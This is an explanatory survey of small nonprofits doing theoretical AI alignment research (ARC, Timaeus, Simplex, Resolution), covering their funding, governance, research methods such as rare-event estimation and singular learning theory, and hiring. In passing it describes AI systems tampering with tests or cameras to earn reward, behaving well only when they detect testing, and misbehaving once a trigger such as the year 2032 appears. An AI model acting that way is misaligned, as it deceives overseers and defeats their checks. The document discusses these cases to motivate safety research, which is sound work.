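# Small research organizations that employ theoretical alignment researchers

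## What these organizations are

A few small organizations pay mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists to work full time on the theory of AI alignment. The best known are the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Timaeus and Simplex. Several other groups study the mathematics of agency. Most of these organizations are nonprofits, and several are in or near Berkeley, California. In 2026 a much larger nonprofit, Resolution, started there and merged with Timaeus.

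Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because nobody writes a modern AI system's behavior line by line. The system is a neural network, a huge collection of numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights automatically until the network does well on the tasks its developers chose. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who co-founded Simplex, said in *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) that such systems are grown more than engineered, because people set up the conditions and start the process but don't control what comes out. A system can do well in training without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding model rewarded whenever its program passes the tests may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to tamper with the tests.

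### Why anyone pays for theory

Most alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model or give it a task, look for bad behavior, change something about the training and look again. Theoretical alignment research relies mainly on definitions, proofs and mathematical models, with experiments to test them. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), for instance, reject a proposed algorithm as soon as they see a plausible way it would eventually fail, which lets them discard most ideas without building anything. ARC concedes on its website that an argument on paper may miss a method that works only because realistic networks have some helpful structure.

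The two kinds of work overlap a good deal. Simplex's founders used a branch of physics to predict the geometric pattern that a small network's internal information should form, then found that pattern in one. Paul Riechers, the other co-founder, told Mahalingam that they don't do theory for its own sake.

One argument for funding theory, even though testing is easier and gives results now, is that testing cannot practically establish very low failure rates. The following example adds some arithmetic to one in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, an account of a two-week visit by someone with a background in statistical physics. Suppose a developer runs a new model on three million random inputs and it never does anything catastrophic. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, zero failures in n trials puts the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so the model fails on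 at most about one input in a million. If people then use the model a billion times a day, that rate still allows a thousand catastrophes a day. The visitor imagines wanting a bound of 10⁻³⁰ instead. Testing would need about 3 × 10³⁰ runs without a failure, and someone or something would have to judge every one of them.

An explanation of how the model works could in principle let researchers estimate the probability of a catastrophe with less effort. Say they knew that a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, that each has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, and that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe would then be below 10⁻³⁰. Engineers already reason this way about nuclear plants and aircraft. However, the estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If one strange input tends to set off all three together, the true probability could be as high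 as 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ times the calculated figure. Nobody can yet analyze a large commercial model this way, and ARC's researchers are working on much smaller toy problems.

The 3/n rule also assumes that test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in real use, and in practice this is often the weaker assumption. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will pass any number of tests and still misbehave in use. Resolution's founders say they want principled reasons to expect that good behavior in training and evaluation will carry over to long tasks in the outside world, where developers can't control the conditions. Shai similarly complains that researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, often cannot tell whether a finding applies to situations they didn't test.

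The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its three founders, two of them cryptographers, argue from the history of cryptography. They point out that early encryption schemes were repeatedly broken and patched. Researchers then wrote exact definitions of security and invented methods that provably met them under stated mathematical assumptions, and those methods have survived decades of attack. The precedent is attractive, but cryptographers designed the objects they proved theorems about, while most alignment theorists study neural networks as they already exist. RESI's founders intend to design new mechanisms and architectures, which partly answers this objection, though AI developers would then have to adopt them.

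Theorists are fairly open about how far they are from guarantees. Resolution's founders note that some simpler learning algorithms have been proven to eventually behave safely, but that no such proof exists for neural networks, and they don't aim to produce one. They hope to prove results under assumptions about training, and then to make real training fit those assumptions more closely. The founders, who want more of this work, also write that none of the existing theory nonprofits has yet affected how developers build the largest models. That seems to me the most serious objection to funding it.

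The case for funding this work anyway is that the alternatives aren't guaranteed to succeed either. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, holds that nobody has a strong argument that the AI companies' own plans will work, according to the summary of a June interview by Reed (2026). The theorists also don't need to think success is likely. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian retelling of a New York Times profile, reports that Mike Winer, a physicist at ARC, puts the chance that ARC helps prevent a catastrophe at 1%. Winer thinks that is plenty, given the stakes. Someone who doubts that the stakes are so high, or who thinks the real figure is far smaller, has little reason to agree.

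### Which organizations count

These organizations pay salaries to alignment theorists, have from one to a few dozen staff, and are neither AI developers nor university departments. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors, lists some of them under a separate heading for organizations that do math, decision theory and agent foundations.

Each part of the definition excludes some organizations. Safe Superintelligence Inc. employs strong researchers, but it is a developer because its only intended product is a superintelligence, as Singh describes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* METR, a nonprofit that began as ARC's evaluations team, tests models and does mainly experimental work. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, where several of Resolution's founders worked, is part of a government.

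These organizations resemble university labs and differ from them mostly in who employs the researchers. A visitor to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found it run much like an academic computer science lab, with projects, regular meetings, papers and talks. But ARC hires theorists directly into full-time research jobs, as its posting *Researcher (expression of interest)* shows, and they don't need a faculty position.

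An organization can be separate from the AI developers and still have ties to them. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and now leads it again, once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to his website. In 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he serves on the Safety and Security Committee, so the head of ARC now helps oversee a developer. ARC is still a separate employer with its own research program.

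Two of the organizations in the table below, Simplex and Resolution, fit the definition only loosely. Simplex was an independent organization with a grant from the Astera Institute when Mahalingam interviewed its founders in August 2025. By March 2026, Simplex was advertising a job at Astera's headquarters (*Senior Research Scientist*, 2026), and Astera now describes Simplex as one of its research teams, though Simplex keeps its own name and research program. Resolution's founders plan for it to stop being small soon, but it is relevant here because of the people it has taken in.

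| Organization | Started | Place | Research subject | Legal form | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 2021 | Berkeley | Explaining a network's behavior from its weights and structure | Independent nonprofit | Active, with Christiano back as executive director |
| Timaeus | 2023 | Remote at first; later Berkeley, Melbourne and London | Singular learning theory, which links learning to geometry | Project under a fiscal sponsor at its start | Merged with Resolution |
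| Simplex | By 2025 | Emeryville, California | The structure a network needs inside it in order to predict | Team inside Astera, a private foundation | Active, hiring through Astera |
| Agency groups | Various years | Various, including Europe | What agents, goals and beliefs are | Varies; some are nonprofits | Mixed; some researchers have formed a team at Resolution |
| Resolution | 2026 | Berkeley, with remote staff in London, Melbourne and elsewhere | Several branches of alignment theory, with AI to speed up the research | Nonprofit | Active and growing |

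The agency row covers groups such as Orthogonal, a European nonprofit whose founders set out to solve alignment with formal mathematics. Gillen explains in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the researchers who went to Resolution plan to continue the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit. Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. It changed its name two weeks later because a software verification startup was already using that one, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

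### How they are set up

A nonprofit has no owners who can take out a profit. It can charge for services, but these organizations get most of their money from gifts and grants. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, calls Timaeus a "startup", which suits its age and size, but investors could not buy shares in it and early staff could not expect to get rich from a sale. Astera is a private foundation, according to its own listing on the job board Jobera (2026). In US law that usually means a charity funded by one donor or a few rather than by the wider public. Astera also has an endowment, which is money it can invest and spend from, so Simplex's theorists work for an institution that doesn't have to raise its whole budget every year.

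A board is the group of people legally responsible for a nonprofit. It normally appoints the executive director, who runs the organization day to day, and can dismiss them. The Alignment Research Center lists Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin as its three board members. Christiano is also the executive director, so he sits on the board that supervises him. This is common in small nonprofits, and it makes the other two members important because they would have to act if something went wrong.

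New groups often start work before they have a charity of their own. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages money for them. *Fiscal sponsorship*, a page from Hacks/Hackers, a media nonprofit that offers this service, describes the usual terms. The project can accept tax-deductible donations and use the sponsor's administration in return for accepting financial oversight and paying a fee. According to its founding announcement, Timaeus began under a sponsor called Ashgro. Sponsorship saves a lot of paperwork for a few theorists who want to start quickly, but another organization holds their money and has to approve how they spend it.

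A general support grant funds an organization as a whole, while a project grant pays for one piece of work that the funder has agreed to in advance. Theorists have a particular reason to prefer general support, because a proof attempt can fail in the second month and the sensible response may be to work on something else. ARC's researchers have reorganized their agenda around a new central question since the early years, and with a strict project grant they might have needed a funder's permission first.

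Runway is how long an organization can operate on the money it has if no more comes in. A group with $1.2 million that spends $100,000 a month has a runway of twelve months. If it hires enough people to spend $150,000 a month, its runway drops to eight months. Directors therefore have to think about the next grant whenever they make a job offer, and a researcher considering an offer has good reason to ask about runway as well as salary.

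Many very small research organizations share office space. ARC is based in Constellation, a co-working space in Berkeley. One visitor learned on a first tour that fifteen to twenty AI safety organizations worked there. Some were tiny efforts aimed at one specific problem, while others were larger, such as Redwood Research. Constellation's staff run the building and provide breakfast, lunch and dinner, so a group of theorists doesn't have to hire an office manager or find a caterer. A few of the organizations there work on related topics. Eleos AI, for example, works on how to treat AI systems fairly if they become sentient.

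That mixing is much of the appeal. Resolution's founders similarly argue for putting many theorists in one organization, because separate groups that exchange ideas only every six months will get very few rounds of exchange if superintelligence is a few years off. Researchers can also exchange ideas without sharing an office. Timaeus's founders began with online seminars and a Discord server, and met in person at workshops and conferences in cities such as Berkeley, Amsterdam and Oxford.

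Sharing a building also makes researchers' views less independent. Antena 3 reports that some outsiders regard the Berkeley safety community as an echo chamber, whose members live in the same group houses, work in the same building and share the same grim predictions. Winer puts the chance that humans lose control of powerful AI within five years at about 50%, and the chance that most people die as a result at 22%. According to the same report, professional forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1%. The two questions differ slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. Winer responds that the people who understand the technology best are the most frightened. He may be right, but agreement among people who live and work together is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views independently.

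## What the theorists work on

Theorists at ARC, Timaeus and Simplex all want to know things about neural networks that testing can't show. ARC's researchers ask how often a network will do something terrible. Timaeus's ask why training arrives at one solution when others would score just as well, and Simplex's ask what a network has to keep track of to predict its data.

### ARC: estimating behavior from the weights

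ARC's early work was on a problem its researchers called eliciting latent knowledge. In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the owners can see the diamond only through cameras. Training rewards the system whenever the cameras show the diamond. The system can earn that reward by keeping the diamond safe or by tampering with the cameras, and the picture looks the same either way. The network may well contain information about what really happened. The problem is to get it out when the owners can't check the answer.

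ARC's researchers came to think they needed an explanation of why the cameras show a diamond. It would be a mathematical object that a computer could use without people having to understand it. They had two uses in mind. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag a case where the usual good result happened for an unusual reason, such as a tampered camera. Low probability estimation would give the chance that the system causes a catastrophe on some wide range of inputs. Anomaly detection is now mostly on hold because nobody at ARC can say in detail how it would work, so the recent results are about estimation.

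If the three independent conditions in the earlier example each have a probability of one in a million, the catastrophe that requires all three has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who can only run the model needs about 10¹⁸ runs to expect a single catastrophe, and about 10²⁰ runs, or a hundred catastrophes, to estimate the probability to within about 10%. Someone who knows about the three conditions can measure each one separately. In 10⁸ runs, each condition occurs about a hundred times, which is enough to estimate its probability to within about 10% and the product of all three to within about 17%. Knowing the structure therefore reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 10¹².

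Those 10⁸ runs can't establish that the conditions are independent, though. Two independent one-in-a-million conditions coincide about once in 10¹² runs, so the researcher will almost certainly see no coincidences. By the 3/n rule, seeing none shows only that a given pair coincides in fewer than about 3 runs in 10⁸. That limit is 30,000 times higher than the rate the calculation assumed, so the evidence for independence has to come from how the network works.

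In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could try to fool it with fake news articles, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies. Hilton suggests randomizing details such as the president's name, so that at least a few of the possible articles would be convincing. An estimator might then find three neurons that each check one detail, and work out what happens if all three fire, even if nobody can write an article that makes them do so.

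#### Tests on small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several estimation methods on transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the model picking one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next in random text of a certain kind, such as Python code or Spanish. The methods had to estimate how often this happens. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they found by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of text. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs.

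The black-box methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that make the token more likely, sampled mostly from those, and gave each result a smaller weight to correct for the bias. The best white-box method started from the network's last internal activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token. It split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. If the two parts are independent, 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

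Importance sampling did best. The recombination method, which Wu and Hilton call quadratic logit decomposition, came second, and a simpler white-box method that fits a bell curve was barely better than guessing a constant. Hilton admits that the distinction between black-box and white-box methods is a bit arbitrary here, since the black-box methods used gradients, which depend on the network's internals, while the white-box methods used only the end of the network. The setting was also very easy. Each input token was independent of the others, and the "catastrophe" was a single token, which a developer could filter out.

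Wu and Hilton still had a reason to prefer methods that look inside the model. A hash function such as SHA-256 scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a string chosen in advance, so importance sampling would find nothing. But because the output behaves as if it were random, it's easy to estimate that a random input gives that string with probability about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

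The ranking of the methods also depends on how they are scored. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton's main score is undefined at zero, so they adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They reran the comparison with a score that can handle zeros and added their own method, which works on activations. It breaks a very rare event into a chain of likelier steps, much as nine one-in-ten events in a row make a one-in-a-billion event.

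When the score penalized high and low guesses about equally, the new method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the score penalized low guesses much more, quadratic logit decomposition beat the new method because the decomposition tends to guess too high. Someone auditing a model for catastrophes might reasonably want that bias. Methods that use activations can therefore already compete on tiny models, but both of these methods extrapolate from sampled activations, which ARC wants to stop doing.

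#### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from analyzing how the network works and never from assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. The term has no formal definition yet. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the idea by estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose 60 of the first 100 numbers checked do. Sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimator might instead presume that even and odd are equally likely and that the result for one number carries no information about any other. It would then add the 60 known cases to half of the unchecked numbers. The total is 10 more than an even split, so the estimate is 50.000001%.

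That presumption could be wrong. ARC holds that there would then be a reason, which someone could give to the estimator as advice. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method, given such advice where needed, can always estimate at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of compute. The intuition is that sampling is a blind search, and a search that uses the network's structure shouldn't do worse. The method should need no advice for a network with random weights, but it probably will for a trained network, because training has built structure into it.

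A single artificial neuron provides a simple example of estimating without samples. A common type, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose its inputs are random numbers from a standard bell curve. Averaging ten thousand samples gives the mean output with a typical error of about 0.006. Calculus gives the exact mean, 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, without any samples.

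In a full network, each layer mixes the outputs of the previous one, and the distributions stop being exact bell curves. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks these distributions with cumulants, a series of quantities that starts with the means and covariances and goes on to measure departures from a bell curve. The method uses the weights to compute each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. The paper applies this method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple standard type of network, with random weights.

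They proved that, for any fixed depth, this method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given high accuracy if the network is wide enough. The saving grows in proportion to the width, the number of neurons in each layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

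The cumulant method was particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. With enough computing power for about 5,700 samples, sampling reveals very little about events rarer than one in 5,700, but the cumulant method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that with a relative error under 30%. Such estimates could also be useful in training. Ordinary training may never encounter a rare disaster, so nothing pushes the model away from it, but a developer could in principle train the model directly to lower the disaster's estimated probability. Wu and colleagues used mechanistic estimates to train a small network to imitate another small network, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

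#### An open contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited the public to improve on its methods. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* concedes that these methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed amount of computation. They could use any method, including plain sampling, although ARC expected the best ones to be mechanistic. AIcrowd, which runs machine learning contests, hosted the competition, with $150,000 in prizes across its two main phases.

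In Phase 1, with networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, sampling did better. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey posted on the contest's forum, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to an unstable 1.3-fold at a depth of 32. The survey covers only published methods, and the leaders published nothing, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. It adds that the organizers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give ARC's approach a better chance.

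Wu and colleagues conjecture that their squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant they track. Phase 2 networks had 16 hidden layers and a width of 1,024, so L/n dropped from 1/8 to 1/64. For K = 3, that makes the conjectured bound 512 times smaller.

In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, a contestant ranked around tenth, estimated that an extended version of ARC's method beat sampling about 200-fold on the new networks. The top contestants were more accurate and used less computation, and 504aldo didn't know how. So the contest supports ARC's claim that sampling isn't the best option for wide, fairly shallow random networks. The claim is still unproven for deep ones, where ARC's conjecture says a good mechanistic method should exist too.

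A larger gap remains between random networks and trained ones. For a trained network, ARC plans to watch the training, record each piece of structure as it forms and give it to the estimator as advice. Looking at the finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would, and a network's weights could in principle hide an algorithm in the same way. If ARC is right, its method would need access to a developer's training runs, which is much more to ask for than a copy of the model. The Alignment Research Center overview says that ARC's researchers don't fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

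#### A former employee's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of its agenda. His biggest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and anyone explaining the model has to take that as given. It is unclear what would stop them from also taking as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which could hide deception.

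In 2025 ARC had no clear answer to what an explanation of a neural network may take as given, but it does now. An explanation may assume facts about the outside data, but it should use the simplest ones that suffice, and it must account for everything the network computes. ARC's researchers used to think they might have to accept the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. Now they want to derive how much losing the queen hurts a given program's chances against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out games. The claim "the model always behaves well" wouldn't qualify as a simple fact about the data, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. Data can also be treated more leniently than weights because training has optimized the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has optimized the outside world that way.

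Matolcsi also doubted that an automatic search for explanations would focus on the right parts of a model. A model may contain the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory that connects them. A search that rewards deep explanations could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never explain the part about deception. ARC's answer is to seek a single explanation of the whole network, roughly as large as the network, so that there is no need to choose what to explain. It expects the estimator to deal with unstructured details by computing for longer.

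They do agree that if an AI system builds another AI system to do its job, ARC's methods offer no guarantee about the new one.

The new answers are clearer than the old ones and easier to prove wrong, which ARC's researchers count as progress. The new answers are also more ambitious, and the successes so far come from random networks, which have no learned structure to explain. Matolcsi's colleagues usually gave the full plan a 10% to 20% chance of working. He puts the chance well below that, but thinks there is a decent chance the attempt will produce some useful technique.

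### Timaeus: the geometry of learning

Two networks can do equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. Researchers at Timaeus study why training produces one rather than the other. They use singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from statistics and algebraic geometry.

The loss measures how badly a network does on its training data. It is like the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. Training moves downhill, and in SLT the shape of the valley floor matters as well as its height. For a good set of weights, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks toward zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC.

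With a single weight w, the volume is a length. If the loss is w², it stays below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) and has length 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 long. The w⁴ valley is flatter at the bottom, so the weight doesn't have to be as precise, and in this sense a lower LLC means a simpler solution.

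A network with d weights and an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum has a local learning coefficient (LLC) of d/2. If a network has two weights and the loss depends on only one of them, the LLC is 1/2 instead of 1. Twice the LLC is therefore a rough count of the weights that affect the loss. In real networks this count is usually far below the total number of weights, because many changes to the weights make little or no difference to the loss.

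Watanabe showed how this kind of simplicity trades off against accuracy. An idealized Bayesian learner with n training examples gives the most probability to solutions with a low value of nL + λ log n, where L is the loss per example and λ is the LLC. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and an LLC of 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 50. The complicated solution's lower loss reduces its total by 0.01n relative to the simple one, but its higher LLC adds 40 log n. The learner therefore favors the simple solution until there are about 43,000 examples, then switches quite suddenly to the complicated one. This gives Timaeus's researchers a reason to expect learning to happen in stages.

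Researchers cannot measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so they start at the trained weights, take many small random steps with a pull back toward the start, and record how much the loss rises on average. A smaller rise means the loss is flatter around the trained weights and the LLC is lower.

In the 2024 paper *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland and several colleagues used this method to follow small transformers through training. Their language model had two layers and about three million weights. It learned common pairs of tokens, then longer common phrases, and later formed induction heads, components that find an earlier passage like the current one and copy what came next. Changes in the LLC coincided with these changes in structure and behavior. So the LLC can mark when something important happens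 in training, even if researchers don't know what to look for. Hoogland and his colleagues still needed other methods to find out what the model had learned at each stage.

By 2025 Timaeus's researchers had extended related sampling methods to models with billions of weights. In one project they estimated how much individual training examples influenced a model's outputs. In another, they found that LLC estimates closely tracked how far they could compress a model before its performance suffered, as one would hope from a measure of complexity.

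Their newer work measures susceptibilities. In physics, a susceptibility is how strongly a material responds to a small disturbance, such as a weak magnetic field. Here the disturbance is a slight change in the data, such as a little more computer code, and the response is how the loss landscape shifts around one component of the network. The researchers can estimate this from the same random steps, without retraining the model. In the three-million-weight model, the response patterns separated induction heads from heads that handle common phrases. In early 2026 the researchers grouped responses to individual tokens in a somewhat larger model and found hundreds of interpretable clusters, covering things like grammar and code.

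The main doubt is whether the theory applies to how developers train models. Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learners, while developers use gradient descent, which follows one path and may never reach the solutions a Bayesian learner would favor. LLC estimates also depend on settings such as the size of the random steps, so comparisons between estimates are more trustworthy than any single value. Developers couldn't use even a perfect measure of simplicity to identify the safe solution, because telling users what they want to hear could easily be simpler than telling them the truth.

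### Simplex: the geometry of belief

Simplex's founders took their theory from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies the hidden structure a system must track to predict a random process. Suppose a machine has hidden states and emits symbols. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the current state, but can keep a probability for each one. These probabilities are the observer's belief. After seeing a symbol x, the observer updates the belief b by Bayes' rule:

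b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) Tₓ(i, j) / Σᵢ Σₖ b(i) Tₓ(i, k)

Here b(i) is the old probability of state i, b′(j) is the new probability of state j, and Tₓ(i, j) is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Take a machine with two states, A and B. In A it emits a 1 with probability 0.1, and in B with probability 0.5. Otherwise it emits a 0. After each symbol it switches to the other state with probability 0.2. An observer starts with a belief of 0.5 for each state and sees a 1:

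- Ending in A: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09
- Ending in B: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.21

The total is 0.30, so the new belief is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. The observer's probability that the next symbol is a 1 rises from 0.30 to 0.38.

With two hidden states, a belief is a point on a line segment, and with three it's a point in a triangle. Each symbol an observer sees maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside the original, and the next symbol does the same to the copy. For some machines, the beliefs the observer can reach therefore form a fractal, with the same pattern repeating at ever smaller scales.

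Shai, Riechers and three colleagues predicted this pattern and then found it, as they describe in the 2024 paper *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer only to predict the next symbol produced by a machine with three states, and gave it no information about the states. They then fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the beliefs an ideal observer would have, and the fractal appeared.

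Predicting the next symbol doesn't always require the whole belief, because two beliefs can give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. The researchers also tried a machine where this happens, and the network still represented such beliefs differently. The information was spread over several layers, not just the last one. So training only on the next symbol can lead a network to represent information about later symbols too.

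A full belief gets very large when the world has many parts. Five independent machines with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief about all of them together takes 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take only 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Riechers and colleagues worked out what geometry joint and separate beliefs would each produce, then checked which one small transformers had. When the parts were independent, the transformers represented the beliefs separately. Early in training, they also tended to do this when the parts weren't quite independent, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate. If large models have the same tendency, researchers may be able to study them one part at a time.

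The researchers know the hidden states in these experiments because they built the machine, but nobody has a list of the hidden states behind English text, so nobody can compute the ideal beliefs and look for them in a commercial model. A linear map can also find information in a network that doesn't affect its behavior. For alignment, it would be useful to read off what a model has inferred about its own situation, for example that someone is testing it, but this is much harder than finding its beliefs about a machine with three states.

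### What this means for an employer

In all three programs, it is hard to tell whether a theorist is doing well. Christiano and two colleagues introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, and the paper showing that it beats sampling on wide random networks came out in 2026. An employer judging the idea after two years would have had little evidence to use.

Even insiders can struggle to explain a research agenda. Soon after joining ARC, Matolcsi volunteered to write a public account of its agenda. He worked on drafts for more than a year but kept putting off publication because he couldn't describe the agenda in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, the two people who understood it best. He published his account only after leaving ARC.

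ARC's shift to random networks helps somewhat, because anyone can score an estimate against the true answer. ARC can also give separate problems to academics who already know a particular kind of system well. A good score is still only weak evidence that the method will ever work on a trained model, which remains a matter of judgment.

Much of the necessary knowledge comes from outside AI. Physicists and statisticians use cumulants, and ARC's worries about hidden structure come from cryptography and theoretical computer science. SLT draws on algebraic geometry and statistical physics, and computational mechanics is a branch of physics. A promising candidate may therefore know one of these subjects very well but have no record in alignment, so the employer has to guess how well those skills will transfer to alignment.

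## How many people they employ, and how they recruit and pay

ARC has added a net of less than one researcher a year since 2021. Timaeus grew much faster and had about twenty people shortly before it merged with Resolution. Simplex began with its two founders and is still small.

| Organization | Date | People | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | December 2021 | 2 | Research staff |
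| ARC | June 2023 | 3 | Permanent theorists |
| ARC | 2025 | 4 | Permanent team members |
| ARC | September 2026 | 5 | Full-time researchers |
| Timaeus | October 2023 | 4 | Whole team |
| Timaeus | Early 2025 | 8 | Whole team, with up to 12 planned |
| Timaeus | Spring 2026 | About 20 | Whole team |
| Simplex | At its start | 2 | Co-founders |

### Growth and turnover

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had two research staff in December 2021, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, according to *ARC is hiring!*. It wanted one or two more people early the next year and hoped to grow significantly after that. Jacob Hilton had joined by June 2023, according to *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, which still gave the number of researchers as three when ARC paused hiring in January 2024. In September 2026 ARC listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike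 Winer. That is an average net gain of about 0.6 researchers a year since December 2021.

ARC has hired more people than this, because some have left. Lecomte, Wu and Winer are on the 2026 list but not the 2023 one. At least two other researchers joined and left in between: David Matolcsi, the critic of ARC's agenda, and Eric Neyman, who is listed as an ARC researcher in an older version of *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page from MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to alignment with mentors. So ARC took on at least five people in three and a quarter years, or about 1.5 a year. Xu, Matolcsi and Neyman are not on the 2026 list, so three of the five hires only offset departures.

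The true hiring rate could be higher, since comparing the lists misses anyone who joined and left between them. It also misses Christiano's departure and return, because his name is on both.

Timaeus grew from four people in October 2023 to eight in early 2025. It was then advertising four posts, and its leaders expected to reach twelve people soon. By spring 2026 it had about twenty. Its net growth had risen from about three people a year to about ten.

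Much of that growth was probably in experimental work and engineering. In the early 2025 round, Timaeus wanted a research lead, two research scientists and an engineer, and the first duty it listed for the scientists was running experiments on language models. In spring 2026, it wanted one engineer and three scientists, each of whom could be an experimentalist to scale the methods up to large models, a theorist to prove theorems, or a statistician to improve the random sampling behind the LLC estimates. If Timaeus had hired one of each, only one of the four new people would have been a theorist in the narrow sense.

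Simplex's size is less clear. Its 2026 advertisements describe a small team, but it also has a group in London and a team assigned to finding where its theory fails, which suggests at least six or eight people. Simplex's job listing *Research Scientist* (2026) gives an upper limit of 57 employees for all of Astera, which also runs a neuroscience program and a separate program on building AI.

### From application to job at ARC

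ARC usually works with people for about ten weeks before deciding whether to hire them permanently.

The Alignment Research Center's hiring process starts with a form. In 2023 and 2025, applicants who got past it took a three-hour test at home, with puzzles in mathematics and computer science, followed by a half-hour phone call about non-technical matters and a full day of interviews at the office. The center offered to pay candidates for their time where this was practical. In 2021 the process was less standardized, with a series of one- to two-hour interviews followed by a paid day of sample work.

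Successful applicants usually become visiting researchers. The Alignment Research Center now offers visits year-round, typically for ten weeks, and most of its team members joined this way. It will also hire people directly into permanent posts, but the standard is much higher. In 2025 it expected to hire this way only people whose research record an outsider could easily assess.

At the end of a visit, ARC decides whether to offer a permanent job. In 2023 it expected to invite about half of its visitors to stay, and by 2025 between a third and a half. Visitors have already passed a test and a day of interviews, so these forecasts show that ARC is still unsure about many candidates after those steps.

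Trials this long are expensive. If ARC pays visitors at the bottom of its salary range, $150,000 a year, a ten-week visit costs about $29,000 in pay. If half the visitors get offers and all of them accept, each permanent hire would cost about $58,000 in visitors' pay, or about $87,000 if only a third get offers. Some of that money pays for useful research, including by visitors who don't stay.

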